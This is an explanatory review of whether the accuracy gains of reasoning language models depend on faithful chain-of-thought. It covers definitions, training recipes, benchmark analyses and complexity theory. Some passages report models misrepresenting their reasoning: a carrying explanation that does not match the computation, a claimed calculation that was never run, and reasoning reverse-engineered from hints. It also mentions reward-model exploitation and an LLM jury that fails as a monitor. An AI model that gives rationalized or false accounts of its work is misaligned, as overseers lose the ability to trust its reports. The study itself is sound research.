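# Whether the accuracy gains of reasoning models depend on their reasoning being faithful

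## What reasoning models write before they answer, and what it means for that text to be faithful

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Developers usually train it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a rule scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The written working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Reasoning models do much better on mathematics, programming and science questions than models that answer straight away. The accuracy gain is a single model's accuracy with the trace minus its accuracy when it has to answer at once.

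Readers also tend to take a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers call the trace faithful when that account is true. A trace could improve accuracy a lot and still be unfaithful. It is hard to settle whether the accuracy gain and faithfulness are connected, partly because "faithful", "correct", "used" and "readable" are easy to confuse, and "depends" has at least three meanings here.

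### How a trace gets written

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a digit. It produces each token through a forward pass, in which it turns every token so far into a list of numbers, sends those lists through a fixed stack of layers, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next forward pass. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes. A reader of the text can't see these computations.

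*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model with 42 layers. One forward pass through the model allows only 42 layers of work in sequence. The number of computation steps that must happen one after another is called serial depth. If the model writes down an intermediate result, such as a carried digit, the next pass takes that digit as input and can build on it with all 42 layers again. A trace can therefore help the model compute its answer, but the answer doesn't have to depend on it. When the model writes its answer, the layers can still read the original question directly and compute the answer without using the trace.

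OpenAI brought reasoning models to wide attention with o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought, with accuracy that rose with both more training and more time spent thinking. The model scored 74% on a hard American school mathematics exam, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary, partly because it might later want to monitor the traces. It said the hidden text would let developers read the model's mind, assuming the text was "faithful and legible", but the announcement reports no test of that assumption.

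OpenAI published little about the training itself. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary base model and gave it a template that asks for reasoning inside one pair of tags and an answer inside another. For each question the model produced 16 outputs. A rule then scored every output on two things with equal weight: whether the final answer was right (it matched the known result, or the code passed its tests) and whether the reasoning sat inside its tags. The training algorithm compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group of $G$ outputs:

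$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and all 16 have the tags in place. The format reward is then the same for every output and cancels. Each correct output gets $A_i \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$, so the update makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The score applies to the whole output, so a pointless paragraph or a wrong step in a correct output gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem.

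An outcome reward, like this one, scores the final answer and ignores the content of the trace. During training with this reward, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the exam series OpenAI had used, and its traces steadily lengthened to hundreds or thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them to score well without doing the work.

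R1-Zero's training did not score the trace, but this is only roughly true of R1, the model DeepSeek went on to release. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first collected a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. A safety reward also scored the whole response, including the reasoning. None of these additions rewards a trace for being faithful.

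Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, note that the published recipe for Kimi K1.5, like the one for R1, judges traces largely by whether they end in a correct answer. Neither recipe uses the existing methods for grading individual steps. This training pushes the model towards traces that help it reach correct answers, but leaves open whether those traces also give a true account of how it reached them.

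### Faithful, valid, load-bearing, legible, monitorable

Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total and the other worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own.

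The carrying explanation is valid, meaning that its steps correctly solve the problem, whether or not the model used them. But it isn't faithful, because a faithful trace accurately reports the computation and the influences that produced the answer. This idea goes back at least to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues asked whether stated reasoning explains the model's actual process for answering.

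Validity is the easier property to check, at least in artificial settings. Puduppully and colleagues use computer-generated word problems, so the correct inputs to each step are known. Their checker tests whether every name in a step was defined earlier, whether the step uses the right inputs, whether the arithmetic holds, and whether the trace ends on the requested quantity. In one problem, two different quantities both equal 21. A trace that adds the wrong one gets the right number but still fails the check. The same generator can also produce problems with more steps than any in training. Researchers call test problems out of distribution when they differ in kind or difficulty from the training problems.

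A trace, or a step in it, is load-bearing if its content causally affects the answer. Jia and Mu test for this by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue from there. If the final answer is then wrong, the step was load-bearing.

A trace is legible if a human reader can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace in a language other than the user's can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

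Five invented traces for 36 + 59 show how these properties combine. Only the two-path method in the first two rows comes from Anthropic's findings.

| Text of the trace | What happens inside the model | Valid | Faithful | Load-bearing | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 95 | It gets 95 from a size estimate and a last digit, and makes no use of the text | yes | no | no | yes |
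| The total is in the nineties and ends in 5; so 95 | It gets 95 in just this way, and would answer 95 whatever the text contained | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 6 + 9 = 16, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 96 | It slips on 6 + 9 and builds its answer from the written digits | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 + 9 = 16, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; so 96 | The prompt mentions a colleague's guess of 96; the model writes 16 to reach it, then builds its answer from the written digits | no | no | yes | yes |
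| A string of private marks | Each mark stands for a digit or a carry, and the model builds its answer from them | yes | yes | yes | no |

The two traces that contain 6 + 9 = 16 are identical word for word, but only one is faithful, so a reader couldn't tell which from the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that faithfulness is a relation between a trace and a computation, so the trace alone isn't enough to judge it. They call a step faithful only if the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through its layers) encode the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output.

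Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. The table has no column for it because it depends on the reader and what they want to know. In both rows, a reader checking the sum can spot the mistake in 6 + 9 = 16, but the same text is useless to a reader who wants to know whether the colleague's guess swayed the model.

Monitoring can also fail when the monitor has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer for 59 computer-security problems. On one model's responses, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a clearly stated claim in the trace that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow. Two human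 reviewers rejected the claim as technically wrong.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) define faithfulness differently in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer, and require a faithful trace to be sufficient, complete and necessary. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer ($H(A \mid C)$ is low), complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known ($I(P;A \mid C) \approx 0$), and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Necessity is another name for being load-bearing, so this definition would exclude the second row of the table, where the text is an entirely true report of work done elsewhere.

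Jia and Mu test the link from trace to answer and make no claim about the link from computation to trace. Separating the two is the more useful convention for studying accuracy. If an experimenter corrupts a step and the answer doesn't change, they have learned that the answer didn't depend on that step, but not that the step was false.

### Computing an answer and justifying one

In some traces the model works out its answer, and in others it justifies an answer it had already reached. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with labeling these "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalization", respectively (CoT stands for chain of thought).

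Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in its Claude models. When finding the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and features for that intermediate step were active inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but Anthropic found no sign of one using its tools. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted value.

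Researchers use two main tools to tell the cases apart. In a hint test, they put a cue in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the cue's influence on the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as the coming answer, from a model's internal activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) combine the two and report that probes can predict a hint-driven rationalization before the model has written any of its trace.

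Unfaithful reasoning can also appear without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and argued well each time. The researchers interpret this reasoning as justifying a built-in bias towards one answer. They concede that the change of wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which would then determine its answer, but they think the evidence is against this.

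If a model has settled on an answer before it writes anything, and would have given the same answer without a trace, the trace can't have improved its score on that question. The gain has to come from questions where the answer with a trace differs from the answer without one. On those questions, the trace isn't just justifying the answer the model would have given immediately, but it might still be justifying an answer the model reached early in the trace, or one it worked out internally while writing.

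### What "the gain depends on the reasoning" could mean

On the weakest reading, the gain requires only extra tokens. Each token brings another forward pass, so perhaps the model just needs more processing before it answers, and the content of the text doesn't matter. Researchers can test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, which add processing steps but carry no information about the problem.

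A stronger reading is that the accuracy gain requires tokens with the right content. The model writes an intermediate result such as 15, then reads it back and uses it in the next step, which it couldn't do if it had written only dots. On this reading, the model relies on the trace to reach its answer, but the trace can help without being a correct derivation or being readable to a person.

On the strongest reading, the gain requires text that accurately reports the computation. There is a decent argument that the previous reading leads to this one. If the model can reach the answer only by writing down its partial results, then those results are all or a good part of the computation, and a reader can see them directly. The argument is right about the steps that had to be written, but it doesn't cover an influence that never needed writing down, like the colleague's guess of 96. It also assumes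 that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to the reader.

Part of this is measurable. Write $a_0$ for accuracy with no trace, $a_F$ for accuracy with filler and $a_T$ for accuracy with the real trace. Then

$$a_T - a_0 = (a_F - a_0) + (a_T - a_F)$$

The left side is the total gain. The first bracket on the right is the gain from extra tokens alone, and the second is what the content of the trace adds. For example, if a model got 40% of questions right with no trace, 46% with filler and 78% with its real trace, the total gain would be 38 points, of which 6 would come from the extra tokens and 32 from the content.

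The equation holds for any three numbers, so the experimenter has to measure them carefully. The filler should be as long as the trace it replaces. The model also has to be able to use filler, because a model that wasn't trained on pages of dots may do worse with one than with nothing. If the invented 46% were 37%, the split would be −3 and +41, and part of that 41 would reflect the dots lowering accuracy.

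Neither bracket measures faithfulness. Two models could both score 40, 46 and 78, and so both gain 32 points from the content of their traces. One writes down the steps it uses and mentions everything that influenced it. The other also builds its answers from what it writes, but it picks steps that lead to whatever figure the prompt suggested and doesn't mention the suggestion. A third model might score 40, 78 and 78, gaining nothing from the content of its traces, even though every trace could still accurately report the model's computation.

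## How much of the improvement comes from reasoning at answer time

OpenAI's announcement of o1 compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without a separate thinking stage. A table at the end gives both models' scores for a single attempt at each question. On AIME, a school mathematics exam, o1 scored 74% and GPT-4o scored 9.3% (12% in the main text). On MATH, a set of competition problems, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%, with a gain of 33 points in physics but under 8 in biology. On MMLU, a broad knowledge exam that GPT-4o already did well on, o1 scored less than 3 points higher.

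OpenAI's charts show that o1's accuracy on AIME rose with the compute (amount of calculation) used for training and for thinking. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further rise in accuracy requires a multiple of the compute already used.

The two models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the 65-point gap on AIME doesn't measure how much a single model gains by writing more. Reinforcement learning may have made o1 better at mathematics even when it answers briefly, and any part of the gap due to that improvement can't depend on the reasoning trace.

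### Splitting the gain between training and longer answers

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated the size of the whole improvement in August 2025. They used the fact that a model's test scores rise fairly predictably with the compute its developer spends on pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ from pre-training compute to score for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Then they took the reasoning model's score $s_R$, found the compute at which the curve reaches that score, and divided it by the compute $C_0$ used to train the non-reasoning model:

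$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s_R)}{C_0}$$

OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1's high-effort performance on GPQA Diamond without reasoning. Training o1 itself probably took less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o.

Epoch split the gain using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without "extended thinking". Epoch assumed that this model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training. If so, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off comes from the training, and the further gain from turning thinking on comes from reasoning at answer time. The total gain was around 10x, with estimates ranging from 1x to 100x, and training and answer-time reasoning contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, each was about 3.2x.

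Ho and Berg give several reasons to doubt their estimate of the reasoning gain. They had few models to fit a curve to, and some models may have seen the test questions during training. They ignored other improvements in pre-training methods, which could make the estimate too low. They also had to guess which non-reasoning model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

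A more important caveat from Epoch is that a model with its separate thinking stage turned off can still work through the problem in its visible answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch's split counts any benefit from that extra text as a gain from training.

An October 2025 reanalysis of Epoch's data corrected for this by comparing the two models at equal length. It plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens the model wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was slightly below that line. The vertical gap between that score and the line is the benefit of training when length is held fixed, and the rise along the line from that length is the benefit of writing more. The table gives the results in percentage points for the hardest MATH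 problems, GPQA Diamond and a practice version of AIME.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 92% is probably a little high, because a straight line can understate what training contributed. Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, so the true trend has to bend near those limits. On any S-shaped curve, though, the gain from longer answers is still much larger than the gain from training.

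A rough calculation for MATH suggests that much of the disagreement with Epoch comes from where each analysis draws the line between training and length. Claude 3.7's longest answers there were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's. If its score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length, then writing two to three times as much accounts for between $\log 2/\log 30$ and $\log 3/\log 30$ of the 28 points, or about 6 to 9 points. Epoch counts those points as training, which would raise training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, not far from half. Some of the remaining difference comes from units, because Epoch compares multiples of compute and the reanalysis compares percentage points.

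Both analyses assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7. Epoch's evidence is that Anthropic described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5, but that description would also fit a model with better training data. If half of the 6-point gap on MATH came from improvements unrelated to reasoning, the gain from reasoning would be 31 points, 28 of them (90%) from longer answers. So the most likely mistake makes answer-time reasoning look less important than it is. The exception would be if those other improvements also made Claude 3.7 better at using long traces, because they would then account for some of the 28 points too.

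A more basic problem with reading 82% as the share that length contributes on its own is that nobody in these comparisons ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 times its usual length. It might well have repeated itself or drifted off topic. Reasoning training teaches a model to make good use of a long trace, so the 28 points need both the training and the text. Most of the improvement disappears if the model has to be brief, but that doesn't mean a model without the training could get those points by writing more.

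### Experiments with known starting models

With open models, researchers know which base model the training started from. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer every training question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They trained one set of smaller models on the answers with reasoning traces and another set on the plain answers, which is a form of instruction tuning. The smaller models came in five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two models in each pair started from the same base model and differed only in the format of their training answers.

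For students trained on general questions, reasoning traces greatly improved accuracy on open-ended mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% with reasoning and 53.6% without. A 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4%, slightly higher than the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The smallest students benefited much less. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 49.6% to 43.5%, and when that model was trained only on mathematics, reasoning also lowered its score on open-ended mathematics. Reasoning gave the higher score in 28 of the 40 comparisons across sizes, training sets and types of task.

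The reasoning students used far more compute, since their traces were 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers. When Boizard and colleagues compared models at equal compute, a larger instruction-tuned model usually did at least as well as a smaller reasoning model. Reasoning models caught up mainly when they had at least 7 billion parameters and the tasks were open-ended. At some sizes, reasoning added about as many points on multiple-choice mathematics as on open-ended mathematics, but the multiple-choice gains took many more tokens per question.

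These comparisons mostly measure the effects of training and longer answers together, but one variation separates them a little. When the researchers shuffled reasoning examples in with ordinary ones, at 25% to 50% of the total, the student models improved substantially on mathematics while still writing short answers. So training on reasoning traces can help a model that doesn't write long ones itself, and the gain attributed to training isn't just an artefact of how Epoch or anyone else divides the improvement between training and reasoning at answer time.

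An experimenter can isolate the effect of reasoning at answer time by keeping the model fixed and changing only how long it reasons. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique called budget forcing. The software shortens a reasoning trace by inserting the marker that ends the thinking stage and asking for a final answer. It lengthens a trace by blocking that marker when the model is about to stop and adding the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

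Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME problems. After training on only 1,000 questions with traces written by a Google model, it scored 50.0%, and budget forcing raised this to 56.7%. On MATH500, a 500-question sample of MATH, the corresponding scores were 84.0%, 92.6% and 93.0%. Most of the rise came with the training, but the trained model was also writing long traces by then, so the 23-point gain on AIME combines the effects of training and of reasoning at answer time. The 6.7-point gain from budget forcing is purely an answer-time effect, but it amounts to only two of the 30 AIME questions.

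Muennighoff and colleagues gave the untrained model more compute at answer time by sampling up to 64 answers to each question and taking the most common one, but it still fell short of the trained model. The trained model's improvement on AIME from longer reasoning flattened out by the time they had blocked the end of its trace six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

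The inserted text also made some difference. Blocking the end marker twice and adding nothing left the AIME score at 50.0% and lowered the MATH500 score from 93.0% to 90.2%. Adding "Wait" each time gave 53.3% on AIME and 93.0% on MATH500. These differences are small, but they suggest that the benefit of continuing depends partly on what the model does with the extra tokens.

The experimenter also has to set the length of the reasoning, because someone who looked only at traces whose length the model chose could wrongly conclude that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. When Muennighoff and colleagues let the model write freely and kept only traces below a length limit, accuracy was higher with shorter limits. They think short traces tend to come from attempts that had the right approach from the start, while long ones contain more backtracking. Boizard and colleagues found that traces for wrong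 answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right answers.

### What counts as not thinking

All of these comparisons need a baseline without reasoning, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter open model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They filled in the thinking stage with one sentence stating that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its solution.

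On two tests of formal theorem proving, the model did no worse when it skipped the thinking stage, though it used less than a third as many tokens. Even without thinking, it did much better than Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same architecture, which suggests that training accounts for much of the improvement on these tests. On the mathematics and coding tests, the model did worse without thinking when it had one attempt at each question. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest number tested (16 to 64, depending on the test) the chance of at least one correct answer was about the same with or without thinking. So on the mathematics and coding tests, thinking mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. This is still an accuracy gain for a user who gets one answer and can't check it.

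Ma and colleagues also limited both versions to the same number of tokens. With about 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, another school mathematics contest, the version that skipped thinking scored 51.3% and the version that thought until its tokens ran out scored 28.9%. The second version was often still exploring when the software cut it off and made it answer. An experimenter who used this interrupted version as the baseline would therefore overstate the value of a full trace by 22 points compared with one who used the version that skipped thinking. On single attempts, the thinking version scored higher only once the limit reached about 3,500 tokens.

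Even when the thinking stage is empty, the model still writes a step-by-step solution before answering. On the coding test, skipping the stage hardly shortened the output, and coding was the one test where thinking stayed ahead even with a small allowance. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that models often keep reasoning even when prompted not to. In the notation of the previous section, a "thinking off" score is usually above $a_0$, so the difference between thinking on and thinking off tends to understate the full accuracy gain. Interrupting a trace can instead make the gain look larger than it is.

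The benefit of reasoning also depends on how hard the questions are. *AdaptThink* (2025) compared an empty thinking stage with a full one, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, high enough to make cut-off responses less of a concern. Thinking brought notable benefits only on hard problems, and skipping it on simple ones could improve accuracy as well as save compute.

### Where current models gain, and where they don't

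The same pattern shows up in much stronger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores for one model, V4-Pro, at three settings: Non-think, High and Max.

| Test | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
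| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Scores on competition mathematics rise by more than 60 points, with nearly all of the gain between the Non-think and High settings. Scores on the command-line tasks rise by less than 9 points. The setting may matter less there because the model works through many rounds of commands and reads the results, so it has a lot of intermediate text to build on even with thinking off.

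The Non-think column is also an imperfect baseline. DeepSeek's mathematics prompt asked the model to reason step by step even in this mode, so V4-Pro's 31.7% isn't its accuracy when it answers at once. But DeepSeek limited Non-think to 8,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max, which may have cut some solutions short. The smaller V4-Flash scored 40.8% on HMMT in Non-think mode, 9 points more than V4-Pro, but slightly less than V4-Pro at both thinking settings. Its Non-think lead probably comes from how much working each model puts in its visible answer rather than from greater mathematical ability.

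The gain is easier to split for V4-Pro than for the Claude models because its starting point is known. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives scores for V4-Pro-Base, the model after pre-training. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 73.5%, while V4-Pro scored 82.9% with thinking off and 87.5% at the Max setting. Turning thinking on therefore accounted for only about a third of the 14-point rise, compared with 82% for Claude on MATH. The comparison is loose, since DeepSeek gave the base model five example questions and the later training covers much more than reasoning. But a smaller share is plausible, because MMLU-Pro relies heavily on knowledge and a long trace probably helps less there than in competition mathematics.

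On the factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, V4-Pro-Base scored 55.2% when given 25 examples, well above Non-think's 45.0% and close to Max's 57.9%. The examples show the base model how to answer but shouldn't supply the facts it needs, so most of those facts were probably already stored in the model. Much of the 13-point gain from thinking could then come from retrieving them more reliably.

Reasoning barely helps on some tasks. Epoch compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in its collection and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI's human raters didn't prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o on some language tasks. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), thinking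 helped DeepSeek-V3.2 with web search and question answering, but the model scored highest for clarity and insight on deep research with thinking off.

Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning helps most where a developer can check answers automatically, because that gives a clear training signal. Mathematics and fiction both fit this explanation, but Ho and Berg point out exceptions, including a test of open-ended creative answers on which reasoning models do well. Benchmarks also tend to favour questions with checkable answers, so a 10% failure rate on benchmarks could understate the rate in everyday use.

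Reasoning training can make a model worse. *Medmarks* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models usually beat instruction-tuned versions on medical tests, but the Ministral reasoning models did worse on almost every dataset, and the tests didn't show why. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training on mathematical reasoning improved problem solving but not instruction following. On the altered mathematics problems in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), most of the Qwen2.5 chat models beat versions with extra mathematical training. The reasoning versions were better at recognising what the altered problems required, but got fewer answers right. Longer thinking didn't seem to be the cause, at least in OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 26.5% on one set of these problems at low effort and 38.5% at high effort.

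On hard mathematics and programming, a large part of the accuracy gain seems to require reasoning at answer time. We can't tell from these scores whether that reasoning has to be faithful. Boizard and colleagues, for example, had three language models grade their student models, with instructions to pick out the final answer and ignore the reasoning before it, so the faithfulness of a trace couldn't affect the mark.

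## Why intermediate text can add capability, and what that implies about its content

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored far higher on competition mathematics when they could write at length before answering. Complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources they require, offers an explanation based on the fixed number of layers in a model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer, a transformer updates the list of numbers for every token, using the lists that the layer below produced for that token and earlier tokens. Information can move up the layers and across to later tokens, but never down. Only the token that the software picks after the top layer returns to the bottom, so a model that writes down an intermediate result can use all its layers to build on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently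 Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero.

### Rearranging five cards

A row of five cards, numbered 1 to 5, is rearranged by following a list of instructions. The instruction 2 1 3 4 5 means that the first card in the new row comes from position 2 of the old row, the second comes from position 1, and the other three stay in place.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
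|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 1 2 3 5 4 | 1 3 4 2 5 |

A model that writes down every row needs only the latest row and the next instruction at each step, so the work per token stays the same however long the list gets.

A model that has to answer at once can shorten the work by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs. This turns 128 instructions into 64, then 32, and leaves a single instruction after seven rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the number of layers doesn't grow. The model also can't just count the instructions of each kind, because their order matters. Swapping the first two instructions in the table gives 3 2 4 5 1 instead of 1 3 4 5 2. Addition is easier because the remainder after dividing a sum by 7 depends only on how often each number appears, and a transformer can count in parallel.

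Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on the card problem. Some models learned to write the intermediate rows and read them back. Others got the same rows as extra training targets but couldn't read them back when answering, which controls for the possibility that the rows help only by adding training information. Only the models that could read the rows back solved the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

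*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 60 possible rearrangements. Models that wrote every intermediate result scored 100% on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote no intermediate text could follow about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This is well above one instruction per layer, so the models must have combined instructions in parallel, but each depth still had a limit.

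Depth wasn't the only obstacle. Models that He and colleagues trained to write only some of the intermediate results scored no better than chance. Four layers can follow 30 instructions in a single pass, so skipping one result shouldn't exceed their capacity. Training probably failed to find a method that the model could have used. Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, scored 62% on lists of four instructions with its full trace and at most 3% without one. Without a trace, it did just as badly on easier variants that need no extra depth. A large drop without a trace therefore doesn't prove that the problem required more serial steps than the layers could perform.

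### What the theorems prove

Theorists model a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and ask how the circuit's depth must grow with the length of the input. They sort problems into classes, listed below roughly from smallest to largest. In all the circuits, the number of gates grows at most polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length).

| Class | Problems in it |
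|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input |
| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1, so the circuit can count |
| NC¹ | Those that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length |
| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory that grows as the logarithm of the input length |
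| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| P/poly | Those that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with input length, so the model can always tell positions apart. Li, Liu and colleagues also studied fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. The next table shows what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in each case, for an input of $n$ tokens.

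| Text before the answer | Slowly growing precision | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ tokens | Only problems in L | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About $n$ tokens | All regular languages, and more | All regular languages, and more |
| Polynomially many tokens | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one read-through. One example is the set of card instruction lists that return the row to its starting order, for which the machine has one state for each of the 120 possible orders. Recognising these lists is also one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Most complexity theorists think they can't, but nobody has proved it.

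To prove that intermediate text helps, Li, Liu and colleagues have the model write the output of one circuit gate per token. For each token, the model looks up the two earlier values that the gate needs and applies the gate. With $T$ tokens, it can therefore carry out any circuit of $T$ gates. Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar proof using the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

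A very short text adds little capability because a shallow circuit can check every possible version of it in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 form only 1,024 possible sequences.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, and some of Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that lets a token read earlier ones). The limits also describe what happens as inputs get longer, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether a particular exam question is too serial for a particular model.

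He and colleagues prove results that apply to any transformer, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on it. Suppose the ceiling is 30% and a model scores 90% with its trace. If an experimenter replaces the trace with text from a shallow procedure that doesn't use the original trace, accuracy can't exceed 30%, because producing the replacement and answering from it is still a shallow computation overall. So at least 60 percentage points of the model's accuracy depend on what the trace contains.

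This also limits how often a trace can be a justification for an answer the model already had. On such a task, the model could have known the right answer before writing the trace for at most 30% of questions. But He and colleagues note that none of their theorems requires the trace to be faithful or readable.

### Why filler adds room but no steps

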